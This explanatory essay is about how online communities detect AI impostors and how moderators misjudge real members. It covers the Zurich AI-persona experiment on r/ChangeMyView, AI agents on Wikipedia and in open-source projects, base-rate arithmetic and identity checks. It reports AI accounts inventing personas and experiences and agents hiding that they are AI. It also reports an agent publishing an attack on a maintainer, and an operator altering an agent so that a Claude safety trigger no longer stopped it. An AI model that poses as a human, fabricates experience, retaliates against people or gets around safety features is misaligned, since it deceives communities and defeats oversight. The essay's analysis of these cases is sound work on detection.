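Another comment, on immigration, came from a supposed centrist with a Hispanic wife. Willison reproduces it in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* as an example of an invented family. According to the comment, the wife's parents immigrated from El Salvador, but her mother "was born here", just inside the border. A careful reader might have questioned this, though both claims could be true, since a child born in the United States can grow up in El Salvador and come back. Real people also tell family stories this untidily.

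Willison also found a problem with the comparison between AI and human commenters. The researchers told the model not to lie about facts but let it invent a persona and past experiences, whereas honest human debaters can draw only on their own. The AI's high score may therefore show that invented anecdotes are persuasive, whether an AI or a person writes them.

The case is also weaker evidence about AI agents than the word "bots" suggests. The researchers objected to that word, telling Reddit users that a person had reviewed and posted every comment. The review was meant to stop harmful comments, but a reviewer could also have rejected comments that gave the account away. The draft doesn't include a count of rejected comments. For each comment that readers saw, another model had chosen what it judged the best of 16 attempts, and a person had then checked it.

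### The moderators, Reddit and the university

The university's ethics committee had received the project for review in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules.

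The researchers contacted the moderators after the experiment had ended. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, but they refused, one moderator told The Atlantic (*‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025). After more than a month of talks, the moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025. They also complained to the university, which had given the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the exchange.

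Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish after all.

The researchers had argued that secrecy was essential, because people who know about a test don't react as they would to a real manipulator. That is a fair reason not to tell the members, but it doesn't explain why the researchers didn't tell the moderators, who could have agreed to a study without alerting anyone else, though they say they would have refused. The bioethicist Samia Hurst makes a similar distinction in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She compares the moderators to a school administration, whose permission researchers need before they study the pupils, and says she would also have required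 the researchers to inform participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

The researchers' instructions to the profiling model are harder to defend because they included a false claim that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Silence from readers

According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers are the only source for this claim, and they wrote it while the experiment was still running. Nobody seems to have published an independent search of the replies. Neither 404 Media nor The Atlantic quoted a reader who had voiced suspicion at the time, but both outlets were covering the ethics of the experiment and may not have looked for one.

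Even if the claim is true, readers may have had suspicions they kept to themselves. Someone who suspects that a bot wrote a comment can scroll past it, vote it down or report it privately. On a forum that enforces civility, calling an opponent a bot can also look like dodging the argument.

Some readers may not have cared who was writing. An argument can be useful whatever its source, so a delta does not prove that the poster believed a human had written the reply. It is stronger evidence when the reply relied on a personal story, such as a survivor's testimony, because a poster who doubted that the survivor existed would have little reason to be moved by it.

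The accounts were also easy to miss, and most members probably never read one of their posts. The researchers said the accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day, on a forum that averaged 7,000, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

Readers had little chance to question the writer. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of the comments that Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. Its 1,532 comments came from 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never posted twice in the same discussion, although the archive lacks about 250 comments that could include some further replies. A climber in the Imitation Game could ask the hidden player what fear feels like on the rock face. A reader who asked one of the Zurich accounts a similar question would usually have got no answer, which is common enough on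 Reddit not to arouse suspicion.

None of this makes it likely that many readers had realized the accounts were AI. When people are asked directly whether humans wrote Reddit threads or tweets, they do only somewhat better than chance, and nobody was asking the readers of r/ChangeMyView. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens of the comments after the disclosure and found most of them "reasonable and genuine enough".

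### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit seems to have been better at detecting the accounts than its readers were. Ho reports that the researchers said they started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadowbanned user can still read and post, but Reddit hides their posts from everyone else. According to 404 Media, the researchers attributed the bans to automated spam filters.

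Both reports rely on the researchers, but a Reddit spokesperson also told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which is consistent with the reported 21 of 34 (62%). Lee said that Reddit had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a filter can block an account as spam without anyone learning who runs it or that a language model writes its posts.

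Neither side has said what set off the filters. The accounts had posted very little when the filters acted, which suggests that the trigger was how the accounts behaved or connected to the site more than their prose. That would fit the research on sockpuppets, in which activity identified accounts better than writing style did. This is still a guess, though, and a spam filter can block a suspicious new account without detecting AI.

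Reddit's filters caught 62% of the AI accounts, and the other 13 kept posting until the experiment ended. That rate is impressive only if the filters seldom block real people, and Reddit has not published how many genuine newcomers they blocked in the same weeks. Reddit says it has since refined its tools.

Reddit shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts. Readers could not see an account's comments once it was shadowbanned, so the lack of complaints about those 21 means very little.

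### Patterns across a thousand comments

Jaidka and Ahmed used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label each comment in the archive. The labels included authority claims, which give readers a reason to trust an argument, such as a study, a law or the writer's own experience. They also marked where the writer agreed or disagreed with the other person. Jaidka and Ahmed then compared the results with earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum.

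| | AI comments | Human comments in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an authority claim | Nearly all | Fewer than half |
| Main kinds of authority | Outside sources (75%), personal experience (65%) | Personal experience more often than outside sources |
| Disagreement and agreement | 93% disagree somewhere, 73% agree somewhere | About equally common |
| Appeal to the forum's own rules or norms | 2 of 1,532 | One of the kinds of authority in regular use |

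Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts reversed the human pattern on every dimension. The difference in authority claims looks large enough to be real. The difference in disagreement may be due in large part to the forum's rules, which require direct replies to a post to challenge it. The Zurich accounts wrote mostly direct replies, while the earlier studies may have included more replies from further down a thread, where people are free to agree. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison with human comments from the same threads is still needed.

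Identity came up in 67% of the AI comments. In 43% of comments the supposed writer claimed an identity, such as lawyer or immigrant, and in 46% the comment referred to someone else's. The second label was applied loosely. Jaidka and Ahmed define it as a reference to the other person's characteristics, yet one of their examples is a comment on mental health that only mentions teenagers. The 43% is the better measure of how often the accounts posed as a particular kind of person.

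Knowing all of this in January 2025 would hardly have helped a reader judge a single comment. In the archive, 75% of the AI comments cite an outside source. If 25% of human comments do, a figure made up for illustration, an AI comment is three times as likely as a human one to cite a source. But at most about one post in 470 came from the Zurich accounts. Finding a citation would therefore raise the chance that a comment came from one of them only from one in 470 to about one in 160, and a reader who accused its writer would nearly always be wrong.

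The same difference is strong evidence when measured over a whole account. The 13 accounts that survived seem to have posted roughly a hundred comments each. In a hundred comments, an AI account would cite a source in about 75 and a typical member in about 25, and the two counts would almost never match by chance. But a lawyer who backs up every argument with a statute would look like the AI account.

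Some patterns are visible only across many comments. Half of the AI comments were between 200 and 256 words long. A single 226-word comment wouldn't seem odd to a reader, but it would be unusual for nearly all of a person's comments to be about that length. The AI comments' lack of appeals to forum rules is even harder to notice, because most human comments don't mention the rules either. This absence may be the closest thing in the archive to a sign of an outsider, since regulars have reason to cite the rules of a forum they care about.

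The published design has no step that gave the model the account's earlier comments. In the generic condition the model was given only the post it was answering, and in the personalised condition it was also given guesses about the poster. Claims to an identity appear in 657 comments, about 20 per account, and only the human reviewer could have stopped an account from claiming to be a nurse in one thread and a veteran in the next. A reader might have spotted such a contradiction without any statistics by clicking on the username, though people do not usually read a stranger's old comments in the middle of an argument.

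Jaidka and Ahmed also knew from the start which accounts were AI, which no moderator did. Anyone looking for the pattern during the experiment would have had to pick out those few accounts among everyone else who posted. The pattern may also reflect this operation more than AI writing in general, since the researchers told the models to persuade and had another model choose the reply it ranked highest.

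### A forum of strangers

r/ChangeMyView has more than 3.8 million subscribers, and anyone who can make an argument can take part. Shafiqah Hudson's first clue to the fake Black feminists on Twitter was that nobody she knew had heard of them. On r/ChangeMyView that clue is useless, because nearly every commenter is a stranger to nearly every reader.

The accounts mostly claimed identities from groups outside r/ChangeMyView. An account posing as a surrogate mother had to convince readers of a debate about paid surrogacy, few of whom had been surrogates. The comments passed as contributions to a debate, which is much easier than passing among surrogate mothers. The researchers also skipped posts that needed recent knowledge, so the accounts never had to keep up with events.

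Members did feel they belonged to a community. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he had found "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas" there, and that the experiment left him feeling violated. Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who was not part of the experiment, told The Atlantic that mutual trust was one of the community's pillars. But this trust did not depend on members knowing one another, so they had no shared past to check a story against.

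The Zurich accounts never faced the repeated questions a newcomer gets on a small forum. On an aquarium forum, for example, a newcomer who mentions a tank crash will get questions the same evening, and somebody will ask again in a month how the fish are doing. The accounts might still have passed, since undercover police officers lasted for years in groups far closer than any forum, but those officers had to stay and live as the people they claimed to be.

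One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report belonged to a tight-knit Reddit group about one faction in a 15-year-old video game. The reader had no doubt that the other members were human and knew many of them well. The reader also said that the group had asked bots for advice on the game and found that it didn't replace advice from a person. Another commenter replied that Reddit was about 95% bots and suggested double-checking some of the group's members.

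## Moderators, false accusations and identity checks

A group's moderators, who are volunteers on Reddit, enforce its rules and usually check its members. They can mistakenly trust an impostor or remove a real person.

### How moderators decide

In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restricted AI-written posts (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2023). Rules about AI were most common in large communities. In the researchers' data, 20% of the largest 1% of communities had one, compared with 4% of all communities.

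Twelve of the moderators said they noticed language, such as stock phrases or repetitive comments. Six looked at the account, including whether a suspicious post matched the way its author wrote elsewhere. Four noticed posts that broke with the community's style, and four caught mistakes about its subject. A moderator of r/museum, an art forum, said that a mention of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of would make them suspicious.

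Most of the moderators also used detection software but had little confidence in it. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people post short fiction, had tried a detector that flagged every poem as AI. One from r/ChangeMyView said the team had several layers of checks and always tried to talk to the user. But moderators start that conversation only once somebody is suspicious, so it didn't help against the Zurich accounts.

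The interviews show what moderators look for, but not how often they are right. A moderator who lets an AI post through seldom finds out, and one from r/news admitted that "there has to be a lot that we're missing". The interviews also predate the best current detectors, which almost never flag a human essay as AI-written, though short comments are still harder to classify.

Checking AI posts takes far more effort than making them. Someone can paste an AI answer into r/AskHistorians in seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it before deciding. Seven of the 15 moderators said that AI posts became less common after their community banned them. The bans probably worked on well-meaning members who hadn't known that others objected, since bots don't read rules, as a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out.

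Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who moderates r/AskHistorians, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) that the forum's moderators used to spend their time judging whether a writer was an expert, and that they now also have to judge whether the writer is human. They have a long-standing rule of removing every answer that isn't in-depth and comprehensive, which presumably helps because they can delete a thin AI answer without having to prove who wrote it.

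Wikipedia's editors have drawn on their experience to write a public guide to signs of AI writing. It covers habits such as exaggerating the importance of a minor railway station, but it also lists signs that editors often rely on and shouldn't. Perfect grammar is one, since many editors write well. Others are formal prose, bland prose, a mixture of casual and formal language, and comments laid out like letters. Russell and colleagues found that readers who seldom use language models make some of the same mistakes.

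The guide also recommends asking editors to explain what they did, which tests whether they know their own work, regardless of how their prose sounds. If a link in an article leads to a page that doesn't exist, the person who added it may be able to point out the typo and supply the correct link.

*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* tells Wikipedia's editors never to accuse anyone on the strength of a detector alone. Even Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors, has given false alarms. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram wrongly flagged some kinds of text, including bibliographies, when the organisation used it to check its course participants' work in 2025. The errors on bibliographies are unsurprising, because a list of references follows a fixed format and contains little of anyone's own style.

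### AI agents on Wikipedia and in open-source projects

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist started writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the prose as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The account then posted that it was an AI agent, built with Anthropic's Claude and run with OpenClaw, a free program for setting up such agents. Wikipedia already banned new AI-generated articles, so an editor blocked the account.

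Before the block, an editor had posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the account stopped writing. This was a useful test because the string would have had no effect on a human. When another editor posted the string again about a week later, the agent kept writing. An editor then found signs that the agent's operator had changed its code in the meantime.

The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and blogged about its treatment. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a post in which the agent complained of being interrogated about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its subjects. Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an AI agent. One replied that they would have to deal with either case the same way.

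On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and routed its connection through other people's home internet addresses. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it stopped editing without ever explaining itself. On March 20, Wikipedia adopted a broader ban on using language models to write or rewrite articles. Gizmodo notes exceptions for copyediting one's own text and for help with translation.

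Volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, have also encountered AI agents. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), says the project accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand the change.

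In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request offering matplotlib a small improvement. Willison (2026) thought the request was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a theme associated with OpenClaw. According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, cited the account's own website when he explained why he closed the request. The account responded with an article accusing him of prejudice. Willison adds that people doubted how independently the agent had acted, since an owner can easily tell an agent to write such an article. The anonymous owner later contacted Shambaugh.

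An agent called Kai Gritun opened over 100 requests to change code in two weeks, and several large projects accepted its work even though the agent had not disclosed that it was an AI (Apostol, *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*). It drew wider attention after it emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program, and introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent". Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, calls the agent's activity reputation farming and fears that agents like this one could prepare the way for attacks on important software (CSO Online, *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent*, 2026).

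Kai Gritun's success is limited evidence that AI agents can pass as insiders, because the maintainers were judging code and may not have asked who wrote it. But the agent then used the accepted code as a credential in emails offering paid work.

TomWikiAssist, MJ Rathbun and Kai Gritun all stated somewhere that they were AI agents. An agent that didn't disclose this and did adequate work would probably not have made the news, so these cases don't show how many others there are. Wikipedia's editors also noted that their older rules against bots targeted accounts that edit very fast or in great volume, while TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace.

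Many agents don't try to fit in. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers whose inboxes are full of vague, AI-written reports of security flaws. Exposing the author hardly matters in such cases, because maintainers still have to spend time reading a report before they can tell that it is worthless.

### Why flags mislead when impostors are rare

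Three rates determine how far moderators can trust a flag from a detector or a member. The hit rate is the share of impostors who are flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine members who are flagged. The base rate is the share of all posts or accounts that come from impostors.

Suppose 5% of a forum's 10,000 comments are AI-written, and a check flags 60% of the AI comments and 5% of the human ones. These rates are invented, although Gilbert cites an estimate that roughly 5% of Reddit content is AI-generated. The check flags 300 of the 500 AI comments and 475 of the 9,500 human ones, so 475 of the 775 flags, or 61%, are wrong.

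There are 19 times as many human comments as AI ones, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table shows what happens when one of the three invented rates changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 475 | 61% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 500 | 475 | 49% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 300 | 48 | 14% |
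| AI share falls to 0.2% | 12 | 499 | 98% |

Even if a check caught every AI comment, nearly half of its flags would be wrong. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more AI comments. The last row is close to conditions on r/ChangeMyView, where the Zurich accounts wrote at most about one post in 470.

Platforms tend to publish only part of the data needed for this calculation. Reddit's automated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments each day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). That figure alone doesn't show how well the systems work, because it leaves out how much spam got through and how many genuine posts they blocked.

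Wikipedia's guide warns against overconfidence but overlooks the base rate. It notes that heavy users of language models judge articles correctly about 90% of the time, and infers that an expert who tags ten pages as AI has probably made one mistake. That would be true if half of the pages the expert checked were AI-written. If only 5% were AI-written, and the expert misjudged a tenth of the AI-written pages and a tenth of the human-written ones, about seven of the ten tags would be wrong.

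However, editors tag pages they find while checking new articles or work that somebody has already questioned, where AI text is probably more common. The base rate can vary within a forum too. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant posts on Reddit, hoping chatbots will mention their products. On an aquarium forum, a thread about which filter to buy would attract more of these posts than a thread about a fish that died.

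Moderators can also reduce errors by checking flagged comments again. If they investigated all 775 flagged comments, confirmed 80% of the AI ones and wrongly confirmed 10% of the human ones, they would act against 240 AI comments and about 48 human ones, so only 17% of their actions would be wrong. But this works only if the second check's errors differ from the detector's. A moderator who rereads a comment and finds it oddly formal may be reacting to the same thing as the detector. Looking at the account's history or asking its owner a question brings in new evidence.

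### The people whom moderators and members wrongly accuse

Gilbert reports that people on r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being AI or of using it, but rarely accuse the forum's actual bots. The targets are often real people with expertise, and one was a famous historian who had been taking part for years. She adds that English learners, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are disproportionately likely to be accused.

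She writes from experience and gives no counts, but her account fits the mistakes readers are known to make. Experts tend to write careful, formal, well-organised answers, and people who learned English at school may have learned a formal kind. Wikipedia's guide mentions that a mixture of clinical and emotional language, which some people take for AI, may come from a neurodivergent writer. Lloyd and colleagues also cite research that found earlier detectors were biased against non-native English speakers.

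An average false alarm rate can hide this. In the invented forum above, suppose that English learners wrote a tenth of the human comments, and that the check wrongly flags 20% of theirs and about 3.3% of everyone else's. The overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but 190 of the 475 false flags, or 40%, are on English learners' comments.

Some of these writers, like the nurse who had a model rewrite her posts, do use AI, for example to correct their grammar. Three of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said AI could help people who struggled to write in English. One of them, from r/ChangeMyView, thought this was acceptable as long as the contribution was still "sufficiently their words".

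A false accusation can drive a member away from a forum. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from r/AskHistorians after its moderators wrongly flagged them, and she admits that the team has banned real people it mistook for bots. Wikipedia's guide warns that false accusations drive away new editors and that writers may change how they write to avoid being accused. If careful writers start leaving in typos to seem human, typos will no longer help distinguish people from bots.

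The moderators of r/AskHistorians delete all public accusations. On r/explainlikeimfive, moderators sometimes watch an account for a while before they ban it. Both practices protect genuine members, though watching gives an impostor more time.

r/AskHistorians also has an appeals system. Appeals let moderators correct mistakes, and they are one of the few ways for moderators to learn that they made one. But they help only people who are willing to argue. If half of the 475 people in the example appealed and every appeal succeeded (counting one comment per person), about 237 would still have a false finding against them, and the most upset might be the least likely to appeal.

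Impostors can appeal as well. Wikipedia's guide reproduces AI-written replies from people whose drafts reviewers had rejected. The replies are full of assurances about following policy and offers to fix any concerns, which a conscientious newcomer might also write. According to the guide, the difference generally becomes obvious once a reviewer gives actual criticism and sees how the person responds. A fluent appeal is therefore poor evidence of whether the writer is an impostor. Moderators can check physical evidence, such as the book a writer quoted from, open at the right page.

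Small forums have fewer people to do all this. In November 2026 a forum moderator described removing a new member's post because it looked AI-written. The member protested, and a bunch of new accounts turned up in support. The new accounts might have been bots, sockpuppets or friends. Computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) advises the moderator to post a short policy, admit that mistakes are likely and let anyone whose account was deleted in error get in touch. It also says that one moderator could not keep up with checking whether every member is human.

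### Whether to stop relying on language

If moderators so often misjudge language, perhaps they should stop relying on it. The argument for this is that a language model can learn to imitate anything people can learn from public text, including slang, shop talk and jokes. On this argument, communities should ignore how people write and look for things that are harder for an impostor to do than for a member.

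A model could plausibly imitate how a community's members write, but many operators don't take the trouble. TomWikiAssist's prose gave it away within days. Judging language takes a reader no extra effort, and current detectors are very good at long texts. Ignoring language altogether because careful impostors can fake it would let in the careless ones too. It makes more sense to treat odd language as a reason to look further, and to require other evidence before banning anyone.

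The argument also leaves out what members know but have never posted publicly, such as what happened when some of them met at a fish show. That knowledge stops being useful once someone describes the show on the forum.

Checks that don't depend on language, such as account history, vouching by members, meeting in person and proof of personhood, can also fail, and each of them keeps out some genuine people.

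### Account history

An old account with many posts shows that someone has kept it active for a long time. If many of the posts predate ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, someone almost certainly wrote them without AI. Wikipedia's guide treats that date as a safe cut-off for individual edits.

But an account's history doesn't show who is using it now. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that a brand can buy an old Reddit account and use it to post as a satisfied customer. Moderators may notice a sudden change in the account's writing or interests when it changes hands, but an ordinary person's interests can also change if they come back after three years with a new hobby.

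Operators can build up a record as well as buy one. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues about an influence operation whose accounts had gained karma, Reddit's reputation points, through automated comments. Kai Gritun's flood of code requests also served to build a record.

Account age by itself is a weak barrier. A human newcomer who has to wait a year before posting freely loses a year of taking part, while an operator can open twenty accounts and leave them idle with little effort. A record that involves other people, such as a year of consistent answers to questions about one tank, is harder to produce, though it may not stay hard for long.

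Requiring accounts to have a long history shuts out newcomers, and a forum eventually dies without them. It also shuts out people who have a good reason to use a new account, such as someone asking about an abusive partner who reads her usual account.

### Vouching by members

A member who vouches for a newcomer stakes some of her own reputation on the newcomer belonging. In February 2026, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto launched Vouch, a tool to bring this practice to open-source projects. According to its documentation, people need someone to vouch for them before they can take part in the areas of a project that its maintainers choose to protect. Maintainers can also block people by denouncing them.

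Vouching relies on knowledge that doesn't appear in posts. Shafiqah Hudson first suspected the fake Black feminists because nobody knew them, and a vouching rule requires that someone know each newcomer. An operator with fifty agents would have to win over a member for each one, unless one agent could vouch for the rest.

A sincere sponsor can still be wrong, as the partners of undercover officers were. On a project where people meet only through code, an agent's good work might also persuade someone to sponsor it without realizing it is an agent. Kai Gritun nearly earned a sponsor this way when several projects accepted its changes.

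Projects can combine their Vouch lists so that each can see whom the others already trust, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. A reliable contributor then doesn't need to find a new sponsor for each project. But an impostor who gets onto one list may gain entry to several projects, and someone wrongly denounced by one project may be shut out of others.

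Vouching favours people who already know a member. A self-taught programmer in a town with no other programmers has the skills a project needs but nobody to vouch for her. Shy people have the same trouble. Members may also find it easier to vouch for people who resemble them.

### Meeting in person

Meeting someone in person shows that a person uses that name and can hold a conversation without time to look things up. An operator can send someone to a fish show in an AI agent's place, but one person can't easily pose as fifty regulars at the same show. Meeting in person is therefore especially good at exposing large groups of accounts. It also gives members shared memories they can ask about later.

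Meeting in person is a much weaker check against a determined institution with people to spare, such as the British police. It also doesn't show who writes a member's posts. A man who attends a fish show may have had an AI agent answering threads in his name for months.

An in-person check can shut out people who are ill or disabled, care for someone at home, live far away or can't afford the trip. These are often the people who most need an online group. A person who hides his religion or sexuality from his family may be safe on a forum only because nobody there has seen his face. A video call is easier to attend but proves less, since software can alter the face on the screen.

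### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood checks that one living person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. Reddit adopted a limited version in March 2026. Its competitor Digg had shut down earlier that month after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

Reddit checks whether a person runs an account only when something about the account, such as its posting speed, suggests automation. The company says these checks will be rare and most users will never face one. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Bots that follow Reddit's rules carry the label "[App]" instead.

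Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* describes the kinds of checks that Reddit uses or is considering, which prove quite different things.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, a login key stored on a device that the user unlocks, often by face or fingerprint | Somebody probably did something on a device | Whether the same person runs other accounts |
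| Biometric service such as World ID, which scans people with a device called the orb | A living person has registered, and has done so only once if the service can detect repeats | Who writes the posts |
| Government ID | Somebody has an identity document for a named person | Who writes the posts |

Reddit began with passkeys and similar methods, which it says offer "no proof of individuality". One person with a phone could confirm a set of sockpuppets one after another, so these methods fall short of full proof of personhood.

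Even a perfect check wouldn't stop a verified person from posting AI-written text, and Reddit isn't trying to. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the question was whether a human was using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. AI-written posts and comments don't break Reddit's policies, although moderators may ban them in their groups, according to a report on Slashdot. The Zurich researchers had a person review and post every comment, so that person could presumably have passed a passkey check on every account.

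The check also misses accounts that give no sign of automation, so an agent that posts at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did, might never face it. Someone can verify an account and then sell it, which the platform would miss unless it repeated the check.

Still, a quick check has an advantage over arguing about prose. A wrongly suspected member can touch a fingerprint reader and carry on, without convincing strangers that she really writes that way. The 475 false alarms in the invented example would then be brief annoyances rather than accusations. Easier checks are also worth making more often. In Fearon's model, if a check takes a tenth of the effort and impostors survive it no more often, it becomes worthwhile when the share of impostors is a tenth as large.

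Identity checks also make more work for an operator, since somebody has to respond for every account that comes under suspicion. This matters little to a person with two accounts but more to someone running thousands, especially if the check allows each person only one account.

Some people can't take such a test, for example because they have an old phone or share a library computer. Others may refuse because they need to be sure that nobody can connect their account to their name, and don't trust the checking service to keep the two apart. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit with Huffman, wrote that something had to be done about fake content but that he didn't know how to sell face-scanning to Reddit's users. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reproduces his post. Reddit calls government IDs the least secure and least private option,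 and says it uses them in countries that require it, such as Britain and Australia.

None of these checks shows that the person is an insider. A verified human can join an aquarium forum without ever having kept a fish. Matplotlib's rule comes closer to testing for this, because it requires a human who also understands the work. Contributors may use AI to write the code, but they must be able to answer a maintainer's questions about it.
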